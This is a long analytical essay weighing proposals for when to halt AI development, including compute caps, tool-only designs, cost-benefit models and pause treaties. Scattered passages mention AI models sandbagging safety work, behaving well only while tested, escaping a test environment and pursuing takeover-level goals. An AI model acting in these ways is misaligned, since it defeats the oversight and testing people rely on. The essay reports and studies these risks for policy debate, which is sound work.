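The caps for the fourth tier are 10^27 operations for everything that goes into a model's output, including its training, and 10^20 operations per second for running it. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, so the first cap is about 50 times higher. A model like GPT-4 needs 10^15 to 10^16 operations per second to produce text at the pace of human thought, so the second cap would let it run at least 10,000 times faster than that. Reasoning models need far more computation, and the same cap would limit them to roughly human speed. Aguirre estimates that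 OpenAI's o3 used 10^21 to 10^22 operations on a puzzle that takes a person 10 to 100 seconds, so it would need about 10^20 operations per second to match a person's speed.

Aguirre chose to cap computation because inspectors can count it, and because very few companies make the chips and only one makes the machines that etch them. Chips could also require a regularly renewed licence to keep running, which a regulator could withhold to stop a model. Developers could not evade the cap by training a small model on a large one's outputs, known as distillation, because the small model's total would include the computation used to train the large one. Aguirre admits that computation is only a proxy for capability, and capability only a proxy for risk. He also admits that better methods will make the caps less effective over time. He would therefore also make developers of tier 3 systems liable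 for any harm, whether or not they were at fault, and executives personally liable for gross negligence.

Unlike OpenAI's charter and its agreement with Microsoft, these caps have all five parts of a stopping criterion. An international agency would oversee them, and its member governments could raise them if, for example, developers could prove their systems safe. The weakest part is the level of the caps. Aguirre set the training limit above what any system trained by March 2025 had used, and he says a different figure might prove better. He did not base it on what people need AI to do or on evidence that danger begins at that level.

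### What people would have instead

Within these limits, Aguirre wants developers to build what he calls Tool AI, which would help human experts without replacing them. To improve nuclear physics, he writes, "we don't need AI to be a nuclear physicist", because there are physicists already. A developer might spend half its computing budget on general training and the other half on one field, such as chemistry. The resulting system would far outperform people at chemistry and nearly match them at most other things. He also wants numerical guarantees like those in aviation, where engineers publish expected failure rates. For some properties, such as whether a person can always switch a system off, he hopes for mathematical proof. Such proofs are currently possible only for quite short programs and simple properties.

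Aguirre accepts that cures would take longer to arrive this way and calls the delay "a real cost". He argues that people can wait until developers know how to build stronger AI safely, and that almost everyone will still benefit. That may be true of humanity over many generations, but it doesn't help someone who is dying now. About 60 million people die each year, so about 600 million would die during a ten-year delay. Nobody knows how many of those deaths stronger AI would have prevented, and weighing them against the risk requires a separate calculation. Tools would reduce the harm from waiting, especially if Amodei is right that clinical trials and experiments on living cells would slow even a very intelligent system.

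Other countries may not limit their AI even if the United States does. Aguirre's plan begins with an American pause on training above the cap, which the government could lift if other countries refused to take similar steps. He also argues that racing to superintelligence is pointless because no country could control it, any more than a fern could run General Motors. This argument would persuade only those who already share his view, since a government that believed it could keep control would try to be first. The scarcity of advanced chips gives him a better answer, because even governments that distrust each other could check who has large numbers of them. That is much easier than searching for a secret germ laboratory.

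### Three systems at the boundary

Under Aguirre's definitions, AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, clearly belongs in tier 1 and would need no permission to train. He classes it as strong in intelligence but not in generality, and it doesn't act autonomously. It used about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, some five million times less than the training limit. But he would make exceptions for dangerous subjects. An expert system for virology might belong in a higher tier even if it only answered questions about viruses, because even limited AI can pose serious dangers.

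Coding agents are harder to place. They write a program, run it, read the error messages and try again, often for hours without supervision, so they are autonomous. The best ones also match expert programmers. Aguirre lists advanced coding assistants as tools, which suggests he thinks of them as narrow. But developers build these agents on general language models, and a system that can write and run software can also analyse a genome, buy a plane ticket or train another model. Regulators would put a coding agent in tier 2 if they judged it by its job, but in tier 3 if they judged it by what it can do.

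Whether a general research assistant belongs in tier 2 depends on its autonomy. Aguirre counts a system as autonomous if people can easily make it so. An assistant that knows every science at expert level but answers only one question at a time might therefore fall outside tier 2, because a short program that feeds each answer back as the next instruction might be enough to make it autonomous. Aguirre concedes that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can turn into an agent. His suggestions include training it to plan only a short way ahead and having it avoid questions about what to do, but scientists would surely want to ask their assistant which experiment to run next.

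The boundary is therefore clearest for systems like AlphaFold, which few people want to stop. The leading general models of late 2026 do expert work in many fields and can operate a computer on their own, so they are probably already in tier 3 by Aguirre's definitions.

People could also get past the boundary by linking tools together. Systems for planning, programming, chemistry and purchasing might each be narrow, yet together they could design a substance, order the ingredients and arrange for a laboratory to make it. Aguirre does not want to forbid such combinations, because he expects much of the benefit to come from them, but he wants people to be able to follow what passes between the systems.

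His way of counting computation helps here because it includes the training of every model that contributes to an output. Six linked models trained with 2 × 10^26 operations each would total 1.2 × 10^27, which is over the cap, although each model alone is well under it. The count restarts wherever a person has significantly changed what one model passes to the next. This gives developers a reason to keep people involved, but somebody would have to decide how much editing counts as significant.

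### Ability without an agent

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, thinks people can have the benefits of even superintelligent AI without a general autonomous agent. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes "comprehensive AI services", each of which performs a bounded task for a client. Its main example is a perfect translator, which might need to know more history, chemistry and psychology than any person does, but whose task is still only to turn one text into another. Drexler argues that if developers optimise the system for quality and efficiency, it will spend its computation on translating and have none left over for planning world domination.

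A service that develops other services would provide new abilities. Someone who needed help designing spacecraft would ask this service, which would build, test and release a product for that job. The finished product would not rewrite itself, and independent systems could check it for faults. Drexler concludes that people would have little practical reason to build a self-modifying general agent, because services could do everything such an agent could.

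He sets no limit on how capable the services become. "Comprehensive" in his proposal covers as much as "general" does in AGI, so he is claiming that one form of AI is enough, however capable it is. He also admits there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. Because building an agent is itself a service, his scheme would make dangerous agents easier to build, and he expects somebody to build them unless others prevent it.

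Developers have followed part of this picture since 2019. They generally train a model first and then release it as a fixed product, and they have automated AI research one task at a time. But they have also sold general agents that take on whole projects, and customers have wanted them. Drexler could reply that the agents he thought pointless were ones that rewrite themselves, which these do not. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 441*, reports that Drexler has since written a short paper, "Framework for a Hypercapable World", in which he again treats AI as an ecology of systems and asks what institutions people need to direct it. That question makes sense if, as he thinks, the technology itself sets no clear boundary.

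Yoshua Bengio, one of the world's most cited computer scientists, wants to remove AI's goals instead. In a 2025 paper, he and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without trying to change it. One part would produce theories to explain what people have observed, giving more weight to those that fit the evidence well. Another would answer questions using all the theories, in proportion to their weight.

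Suppose an action has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing serious harm under a theory with 90 per cent of the weight, and a 20 per cent chance under a rival theory with the other 10 per cent. A system that used only the leading theory would estimate the risk at 0.1 per cent. Scientist AI would use both theories and estimate it at 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.2, or about 2.1 per cent. Bengio and his colleagues propose using such estimates to control other AI systems, and a rule against anything riskier than 1 per cent would block this action.

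If Scientist AI works as intended, people would not have to worry that it was pursuing its own aims, but they would still have to worry about its users. Anyone can ask it what to do next, do it, report the result and ask again, and a simple program can run the same loop. Bengio, like Drexler, proposes a safer form of AI but does not set a level at which to stop, so either design would need something like Aguirre's caps to limit capability.

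### Enough for one purpose

Another way to decide how much AI capability is enough is to choose a single job and build only what it requires. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has long worried that even if one careful group builds AI safely, a careless group will soon follow. He wanted the careful group to use its system for one "pivotal act" that would prevent this. By 2017 MIRI was describing its target as a minimal system that could end the period of acute risk, leaving people time to decide what to do next. Yudkowsky's usual example is melting all the world's GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI. He does not recommend this, but it gives an idea of how drastic he thinks the act would have to be.

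He describes a smaller task to show what a definite end would look like. An AI system has to put two strawberries on a plate, identical down to their cells, and then do nothing else. Copying a strawberry that closely would take remarkable biotechnology, but anyone with a microscope could check the result, and the system would have no reason to continue afterwards.

A target of this kind is definite in principle because, for any task that some system can do, there must be a least capable system that can do it. The plan works if that system is also safe. On an illustrative scale of capability, the task probably requires level 6 and systems are probably safe up to level 7. Each estimate is equally likely to be right, one level too low or one level too high, independently of the other. A developer who goes straight to level 7 will certainly be able to do the task, but has a one in three chance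 of building something unsafe. A developer who tries level 6 first, and moves to 7 only if 6 is too weak, cuts that chance to one in nine. In that case the task needs level 7 but systems are safe only up to level 6, so no level would have worked.

Real developers would have much less information. Capability has no single scale, so one system might do the job through engineering and another through persuasion, and they would be dangerous in different ways. Nobody can rehearse an act that changes the whole world. The capability needed for that act also rises as rivals improve, because a system that could restrain this year's AI may be too weak to restrain next year's. Developers would have to find the safe level by testing, and a capable system might behave well only while it was being tested.

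Yudkowsky eventually concluded that no level of AI capability is both safe and sufficient. In 2022 he argued that nobody had been able to name a pivotal act that a system too weak to be dangerous could perform, and he doubted that one exists. He and MIRI now call for an international halt to superintelligence development. His critics can reply that he asked too much of a single system, and that many smaller safety improvements might together achieve what no single act could.

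The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful about such improvements. In "AI for AI safety" (2025) he describes a possible "sweet spot" in which AI can greatly speed up safety work but cannot yet overpower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. The work includes finding better alignment methods, measuring risks and helping people enforce restraint. No single act has to succeed, and developers can use each improvement to handle the next model more safely. Carlsmith would like developers to stay in the sweet spot for as long as they can.

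They might find it hard to tell when they had entered it. Carlsmith points out that researchers can check some safety work by experiment, while other work consists of arguments about systems that do not exist yet. A model could write persuasive but mistaken arguments of this kind, or deliberately do poor work, and its developers might rely on it too soon. They might also notice too late that they had left. In 2026, OpenAI's models were already helping to supervise the training of their successors, and some of OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment that year.

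Good safety researchers are also likely to be good at making AI more capable, and the same is true of AI systems. Suppose that, without help from AI, the necessary safety work would take twelve years and dangerous AI would arrive in six. A model that tripled the speed of both kinds of research would cut these periods to four years and two, so dangerous AI would still arrive first. If developers used the model only for safety work, they would finish that work in four years, two years before dangerous AI arrived.

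## Calculating when to stop: benefit against risk

Aguirre accepts that his limits would delay cures, but he doesn't work out how much delay the extra safety is worth. Several economists and philosophers have tried to, by measuring AI's benefits and the risk of extinction in the same units and looking for the point where going further would do more harm than good. This kind of calculation could provide a reason, which Aguirre doesn't give, for setting the trigger for his caps at one level rather than another.

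### How long to use a dangerous technology

The simplest model comes from *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones. In the model, AI raises everyone's consumption at a rate g for as long as people use it, and each year of use carries a probability d that everyone dies. People use it for T years and then stop for good, after which the danger is over and consumption stays constant. Jones treats all the growth and danger as arriving at once, so T effectively measures how much AI people use.

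By the end, consumption has grown from c₀ to c = c₀e^(gT), and humanity has survived with probability e^(−dT). Let u(c) be the welfare a person gets from a year of life at consumption c, with death counting as zero. The best T is the one that makes this as large as possible:

e^(−dT) × u(c)

Population size and the weight people give to later years multiply the whole expression, so they don't change the best T.

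Using AI a little longer has an expected cost of d × u(c), the added chance of extinction times the welfare that extinction would destroy. The gain is g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the welfare from one more unit of consumption. People should carry on while the gain is larger and stop when the two are equal, which happens when

u(c) ÷ (c × u′(c)) = g ÷ d

Jones's calculation says to stop when the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, reaches the growth AI brings for each unit of risk. Jones puts that value at about 6 in the United States today, because a typical estimate values a year of life at $250,000 and consumption per person is about $40,000. As people get richer, they have more to lose by dying and less to gain from buying more, so the value of a year of life rises until it reaches the stopping point.

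If g is 10 per cent and d is 1 per cent, people should stop when a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption. How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a parameter for risk aversion. If the parameter is 1, welfare follows the logarithm of consumption, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. With today's consumption set at 1, u(c) = 6 + ln c, and the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, is also 6 + ln c. This value reaches 10 when ln c = 4, so consumption has to grow about 55-fold, which takes 40 years. The chance of surviving those years is e^(−0.4), or 67 per cent.

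With a parameter of 2, u(c) = 7 − 1/c. Welfare is already 6 and can never exceed 7, however rich people become. The left side becomes 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when c is 11/7, or about 1.57. Reaching that level takes 4.5 years and carries an extinction risk of about 4 per cent. Jones reports these figures.

In the logarithmic case, people accept a one in three chance of extinction to raise expected welfare by only about 12 per cent, from 6 to 0.67 × 10 = 6.7.

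If d is 2 per cent, g ÷ d is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so people should never start, even with logarithmic welfare. Never starting becomes the best choice once the yearly risk reaches 1.67 per cent. At 1.5 per cent the best T is under seven years, compared with 40 years at 1 per cent. Nobody can estimate the risk of extinction from AI to within half a percentage point, and Jones says his own two values are "completely made up". The rule is therefore much more useful for showing what people disagree about than for deciding when to stop.

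The answer also differs between people. With a risk of 2 per cent and a parameter of 2, a year of life for a person who consumes half the American average is worth 7 × 0.5 − 1 = 2.5 years of that person's own consumption. This is well below 5, so that person would want to use AI for more than five years, while the average American would not want to use it at all.

### Riches and longer lives

Jones also considers a one-time choice between adopting AI and doing without it, where all the risk comes at the moment of adoption. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and people live 100 years on average. The table shows the highest risk of extinction worth accepting for three kinds of success.

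| Risk-aversion parameter | 10% growth, same lifespans | Infinite consumption, same lifespans | 10% growth, lifespans doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With a parameter of 2, even infinite consumption is worth a risk of only about 7 per cent. Jones discounts future welfare at 2 per cent a year, 1 point for mortality and 1 for impatience after allowing for births. The maximum welfare of 7 a year for ever is worth 7 ÷ 0.02 = 350. Ordinary growth already provides 325, so the acceptable risk is 1 − 325/350, or 7.1 per cent. Someone who agrees with Frankfurt that more money matters little once people have enough should find this result natural.

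Longer lives raise the acceptable risk far more than greater wealth does. If AI halves mortality, the discount rate falls to 1.5 per cent, the same maximum is worth 7 ÷ 0.015, or 467, and the acceptable risk rises to 30 per cent. Extra years don't lose value the way extra purchases do, because each one is another year to enjoy everything else.

In Jones's model, whether caring about the distant future makes people more cautious depends on whether AI lengthens lives. In the case of infinite consumption, lower discounting cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if AI leaves lifespans unchanged. But if AI also halves mortality, the acceptable risk rises above 90 per cent. This is partly because the model keeps birth rates the same, so longer lives make the population grow faster for ever. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births, doubling lifespans justifies a risk of up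 to 50 per cent. Even that result depends on counting a world with twice as many people as twice as good, which many people would reject.

### When to launch

Nick Bostrom centres his calculation on longer lives. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), he considers only the interests of people alive today, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. Nearly all of them will be dead within a century without superintelligence, so he compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, rather than to Russian roulette.

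People alive now have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that superintelligence could keep everybody's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If launching it carries a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

or when x is below about 97 per cent. The figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years, the break-even risk would be 33 per cent.

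This compares an immediate launch with never launching. Waiting is a third option, and it is worthwhile if safety research reduces the risk faster than people die. Bostrom derives the best launch date from three rates: mortality before the launch (m₀, or 1/40 a year), mortality after it (m₁, or 1/1,400), and the rate r at which the risk falls. Rearranged, his formula gives a trigger level. People should launch once the risk has fallen to

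(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

If safety research cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year, r is about 0.105 and the trigger is a risk of 18.6 per cent. The risk takes eight months to fall to that level from 20 per cent, and a little over nine years from 50 per cent. As a stopping criterion, the trigger is a release condition, and an alarmingly permissive one, since it allows a launch with almost a one in five chance of killing everybody.

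The best delay is shorter when safety progress is very fast or very slow. With a starting risk of 50 per cent, the formula gives a delay of 1.7 years if the risk falls by 90 per cent a year, because the work is soon done. If the risk falls by only 1 per cent a year, the formula gives no delay, because too many people would die before waiting made much difference.

Bostrom then varies how people value the years ahead. These are the best delays when the risk falls by 10 per cent a year:

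| Assumption | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Later years discounted at 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Also, life after launch is twice as good | No delay | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Also, extra years gradually lose value | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting lengthens the wait because most of the reward is centuries away, while the danger is immediate. The effect is modest in the table but large when safety research is slow. With a starting risk of 80 per cent that falls by 1 per cent a year, a 3 per cent discount rate increases the best delay from 14 years to 76. But discounting can also shorten the wait if life after the launch would be very much better, because an impatient person wants that life to begin sooner.

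Bostrom's risk-aversion parameter (0.26) and Jones's (2 or 3) measure different things, so Bostrom's lower figure doesn't mean he is being reckless. Jones's describes how extra consumption loses value within a year, while Bostrom's describes how extra years lose value within a life. Bostrom takes his figure from studies of how patients and others value length of life, but no one in those studies had lived for centuries.

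### A short pause near the end

The formula assumes that risk falls steadily, but Bostrom thinks researchers will learn fastest just after a system capable of AGI exists, because they can then study the actual system and use it to help with safety work. He therefore recommends moving quickly to that point and pausing briefly before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

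In one of his examples, such a system already exists. Safety work reduces the risk at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about four months, 25 per cent for the following year, and 5 per cent for the five years after that. The best pause lasts 1.3 years, until the end of the second period, whether the risk starts at 20 or 50 per cent. By then the risk has roughly halved, to about 10 or 26 per cent respectively.

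The brief pause thus follows almost directly from the assumed schedule. If the rate in the third period is 10 per cent instead of 5, the best pause for a starting risk of 50 per cent becomes 4.1 years. Bostrom's reasons for expecting a burst of progress are sensible, but he has no data on how long it would last.

Testing can let the launch date depend on evidence instead of being fixed in advance. Bostrom models a weak test that a system fails with a probability equal to its risk, so a system with a 20 per cent chance of causing extinction passes four times out of five. Even a test this weak helps. It shortens the average wait before launch from 6.3 years to 4.2 in one scenario and lengthens it from 3.9 years to 5.1 in another. He adds that testing is useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

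Other medical progress would allow a longer wait. If people could already expect to live 1,400 years without superintelligence, and discounted the future at 1.5 per cent a year, the best pause in the first example would rise to almost 15 years for a starting risk of 50 per cent. This somewhat supports Aguirre's preference for specialised tools, because a narrow system that slowed ageing would save lives and reduce the harm from delaying the dangerous one.

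### Whose lives count

Bostrom had reached a very different conclusion 23 years earlier. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) takes the view of a utilitarian who wants as many good lives as possible, including those of people who don't exist yet. He estimated that our local supercluster of galaxies could support 10^23 people at a time, so every second of delay in settling it forgoes more than ten trillion potential lives. But reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years, because galaxies last for billions of years and 1 per cent of a billion years is 10 million years.

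The two papers are consistent, though they differ in whose deaths they treat as a reason not to wait. The earlier one already says that someone who counts mainly existing people should put more emphasis on speed, since those people need the technology before they die of old age.

*A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the risk of launching AGI against the other dangers humanity faces while it waits. Waiting is worthwhile as long as a year's delay improves the odds of a safe launch by more than that year's background risk. If the background risk of extinction is 0.1 per cent a year, and the risk from AI starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, humanity should launch after 29 years, when AI's risk is down to about 0.9 per cent. For people concerned only with their own lifespans, Bostrom's formula gave a wait of eight months for the same technology and the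 same safety progress.

Individuals' interests also differ. Bostrom's formula gives a trigger level of 54 per cent for someone of about 80 with eight years left to live, and 13 per cent for a young adult with 60 years left. He points out that the old, the sick and the poor generally have more to gain from an early launch, and that a policy giving priority to the worst off would favour shorter delays.

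The 2003 argument also has a weak premise, since it assumes humanity will last for an extremely long time once it gets past AI. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts this. According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, he examined three arguments that today's dangers are a temporary "time of perils" and found none of them convincing. If the risk of extinction stayed at 1 per cent a century, humanity could expect to last about 10,000 years. Cutting the risk by one percentage point would then be worth a delay of about 100 years, which is far longer than anything in Bostrom's table but far shorter than 10 million years.

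Most published criticism of the 2026 paper concerns whom it counts. In the discussion below *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit objects that ordinary people also want their children to be happy and the world to continue, and that a count of life-years leaves this out. Bostrom answers that love for children favours waiting but love for parents favours speed. Oliver Habryka argues that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replies that he doesn't endorse the view as a whole, and that it is worth working out one component of a complicated morality at a time.

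Another commenter reran the model for people willing to give up 10 per cent of their life expectancy for future generations. With a starting risk of 20 per cent that falls by a tenth each year, the delay grows from eight months to 11 years. This lowers the risk at launch from about 19 per cent to 6 per cent, and people still expect to live another 1,008 years on average. A mild concern for future generations is therefore enough to defeat the argument for launching quickly. But the sacrifice is shared very unevenly, because about a quarter of the people alive at the start would die during the wait.

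The average also does not show how the deaths and added years of life are distributed. Bostrom notes that x can stand for the expected share of people who die, instead of the chance that everyone does. A commenter points out that by the simplest version, killing 97 per cent of people would be worthwhile if the other 3 per cent lived 1,400 years, because 0.03 × 1,400 is 42, slightly more than 40. Bostrom responded that the simple version shows only when life expectancy rises, and was not meant to show which risks are acceptable. Jones's model also treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10 per cent of people, though he acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse.

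In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as a case for rushing ahead and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom, however, writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

### Whether waiting makes people safer

Jones's main model assumes that the risk from AI never falls, so waiting only postpones it. He notes, however, that it may be best to delay until safety work can reduce the risk no further. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) extends his model to allow for safety progress during a pause. In August 2025 Houlden corrected a coding error that had produced solutions that were only locally best, and in the corrected version pausing is the better choice in some cases.

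Jones also assumes that people are perfectly safe once they stop. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue that this is wrong if any dangerous technology already exists. Further progress can then reduce danger by producing protective technologies and by making people rich enough to spend more on safety. They conclude that total risk is typically lowest when technology grows at a rate above zero, which may be high.

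If a stage of development carries a 0.2 per cent chance of catastrophe each year until people invent a defence, and the defence takes 100 years, the total risk is about 18 per cent. Inventing it in half the time reduces the total to under 10 per cent. But speed reduces risk in this way only when the danger comes from time spent in the stage. Reaching a dangerous step sooner, such as switching on a superintelligence, doesn't make that step any safer.

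Their result therefore applies less to AI than it may seem to. The blog post *On “Existential Risk and Growth”* (2026) concludes that zero growth is never safe once danger exists and that this undermines much of the case for a pause. But a pause on one technology isn't zero growth, since a society could stop training larger models and still develop vaccines. A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, which discusses the earlier work, also suspects that the argument fails if the most dangerous stage is dangerous enough, and gives AGI as the likely example. People might then do better to put more resources into safety than to hurry through that stage.

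McAleese (2022) concludes in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that delaying superintelligence tends to reduce total existential risk if AI is a large part of it, and to increase it if AI is a small part. Delay gives people more time to solve alignment, but leaves them exposed for longer to dangers that superintelligence might have removed, such as engineered diseases. On Ord's figures, AI accounts for more than half of the existential risk over the next century, which would favour delay.

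### Stops that go wrong

All these calculations assume that somebody can choose a stopping date and keep to it. The forum post *Modifying Jones’ AI Dilemma Model* calls this "a big if". Whether anyone could enforce a stop is a separate problem, but the possibility that it would fail affects the calculation.

Suppose a five-year pause would reduce the risk from 20 to about 12 per cent if it held. If there is an even chance that work instead moves to a careless developer whose system carries a 30 per cent risk, the expected risk is about 21 per cent, slightly worse than launching at once. The pause becomes worthwhile if its chance of holding is above 56 per cent.

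Bostrom lists many other ways a pause could backfire. It might come too early and discredit later pauses, or exempt military projects. Chips and methods might keep improving, so that capability jumps when the pause ends. The pause might also never end, because each year people would find a reason to wait one more. His formula could prevent that if people commit to ending the pause at a set level of risk instead of on a set date. The remaining wait then gets shorter as safety work brings the risk closer to that level. But people would have to agree on how large the risk was, and reasonable estimates differ by far more than it takes to change the formula's result.

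Bostrom is least worried about a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead on extra precautions, because it ends by itself when a competitor catches up. In early 2026 he estimated that the leading company was a few months ahead, but the pause in his example lasts more than a year.

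## Proposals to stop until stated conditions are met

Under Bostrom's formula, people should launch a superintelligence once the risk has fallen to a certain level, so they have to agree on how large the risk is. Campaigners outside the AI companies have mostly asked developers to stop now and resume only when certain conditions are met, which requires no formula.

### Five proposals since 2023

The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that Aguirre co-founded, made the first widely known request of this kind. In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, it published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, wants a treaty that forbids such training until developers can guarantee its safety. In 2024, another group, ControlAI, published *A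 Narrow Path*, a plan to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years.

The shortest proposal, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025), calls for a prohibition and sets two conditions for lifting it. The longest, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025), is a complete draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI.

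| Proposal | Trigger | What stops | What would allow resumption | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pause Giant AI Experiments* | A system "more powerful than GPT-4" | Training, for at least six months | The end of the period | The laboratories, or governments if the laboratories don't act |
| PauseAI | Over 10^12 parameters, or over 10^25 operations in training, or abilities expected to exceed GPT-4's | Training of general systems | Guaranteed safety and democratic control | An international agency |
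| *A Narrow Path* | AI that improves AI, can break out of its environment, has no known bounds or could become superhuman | Development, for 20 years | A science of intelligence and AI that is safe by design | Countries, then an international system |
| Future of Life Institute's Statement | Superintelligence | Its development | Broad scientific consensus and strong public buy-in | Nobody named |
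| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 operations in training, or 10^23 in further training of an existing model | Training above the limit, and research towards superintelligence | Suggestions only | The United States and China, by consensus |

It was not entirely clear which models the letter counted as more powerful than GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) refers to models "larger than GPT-4", but a model can be more powerful without being larger, as reasoning models later showed. PauseAI avoids this problem by counting any system that exceeds one of three thresholds. However, its training threshold is 10^25 operations, about half of what GPT-4 took to train, so its definition of "more powerful than GPT-4" includes GPT-4 itself.

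ControlAI's triggers describe what a system can do. The blogger starship006 lists them in *Critique of The Narrow Path* (2024) and objects that enforcing them would be costly and unpopular. Developers have since arguably crossed two of these triggers. Earlier OpenAI models helped supervise the training of GPT-6 Astra, and some of the company's models broke out of a test environment in July 2026. A government that adopted these conditions now would have to withdraw existing systems as well as prevent new ones.

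Scher and colleagues set by far the lowest limit on training computation, at a twentieth of what was used to train GPT-4 and a thousandth of Aguirre's cap. Between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded it by mid-2025. People could keep using those models but could not train them much further. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capability directly, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. They define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and nobody can safely test for that. Their draft therefore presumes that any unauthorised training above the limit is an attempt to build superintelligence, so inspectors would only have to count the operations used in training.

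Counting training operations is not enough for a long halt, because better methods cut the number needed for a given ability to about a third each year. After five years, a training run of 10^24 operations could achieve what takes 3^5 × 10^24, or about 2.4 × 10^26, today. The draft therefore also prohibits research into better methods for training general models, though Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". A six-month pause could omit this prohibition.

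### What would count as scientific consensus

The Statement's first condition is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". The word "will" makes this demanding, because scientists would have to believe that whoever builds superintelligence is going to do it safely. That would require a method that works, and the builders would have to use it, resist pressure from competitors to cut corners, and stop thieves from copying the result.

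The evidence would presumably include control methods that outsiders had tried and failed to defeat across several generations of weaker systems, and a theory of why those methods should also work on a stronger one. A drug company can first test a new drug on a few volunteers, but a superintelligence can't be tested on a similarly small scale. Bostrom expects researchers to learn fastest once they have a very capable system to study. If he is right, a ban would prevent researchers from gathering some of the evidence needed to lift it. Supporters of a ban can answer that researchers still have plenty to learn from existing models, since nobody can reliably stop even those from lying or cheating.

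Whether scientists have reached consensus depends on how many must agree, and on what. In a 2023 survey cited by Scher and colleagues, 38 per cent of researchers from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, from AI that outperforms people at every task. The other 62 per cent put the chance lower. If consensus means that most researchers put the chance below 10 per cent, the field had reached it two years before the Statement. If it means that nine in ten put the chance below 1 per cent, the field was at least 28 percentage points short.

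The Statement does not specify who would make the judgement. The organisers of a survey would have to decide whether to include researchers at AI companies, who have a financial interest in the answer but are also many of the people who know the systems best. A panel like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, in which scientists assess published research and governments approve the summary line by line, would be slower than a survey but would have to give its reasons.

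Some researchers will probably always agree with Yampolskiy that nobody can control a superintelligence. Their dissent need not block it for ever, because "broad" does not mean unanimous. If the rule required 80 per cent agreement, a tenth of the field could not block release but a quarter could. The proportions might also shift during a long ban, as researchers who wanted to build superintelligence moved to other work and those who never wanted it made up more of the field. To prevent this, somebody would have to settle at the start whose opinions count and how many must agree.

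### What would count as public buy-in

Public support is easier to establish, because countries already have ways of counting it. A referendum or a vote in an elected legislature would do, and perhaps a series of polls. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, thezvi cites one poll in which 64 per cent agreed with the Statement. Deciding which public has to agree is harder. A superintelligence built in California would affect people in Lagos, who cannot vote there. But if every country had to agree, any one of them could keep the condition from being met.

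The public could block superintelligence permanently, even if every scientist thought it safe. This is easier to defend than a permanent block by dissenting scientists. When scientists disagree about safety, some of them must be wrong, but people who would rather keep their jobs, or who don't want machines cleverer than themselves, are not making an error.

PauseAI's condition of democratic control differs from the Statement's condition of buy-in. Voters might agree to superintelligence once and have no say over it afterwards, which would meet the Statement's condition but not PauseAI's.

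### Who has to prove what

Proponents of a halt usually argue that nobody could control a superintelligence with present methods, and that the first failure may be impossible to undo. They conclude that the burden of proof lies with those who want to build one. The 2023 letter had already stated this conclusion more generally, saying that developers should build powerful systems only once "we are confident that their effects will be positive", and that larger possible effects require more confidence.

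MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) defends the first premise by arguing that AI will not stop at human level. In the board game Go, programs had never won a match against even the weakest professionals, but within a year they never lost one to the best. The paper also argues that a superintelligence would very probably pursue goals, and that these would very probably be the wrong ones. Training, rather than engineers, sets the hundreds of billions of numbers in a model, and nobody understands them well enough to give the model a particular goal by adjusting them by hand. Scher and colleagues add that developers have failed at easier versions of the problem, since users can still trick models into giving forbidden answers.

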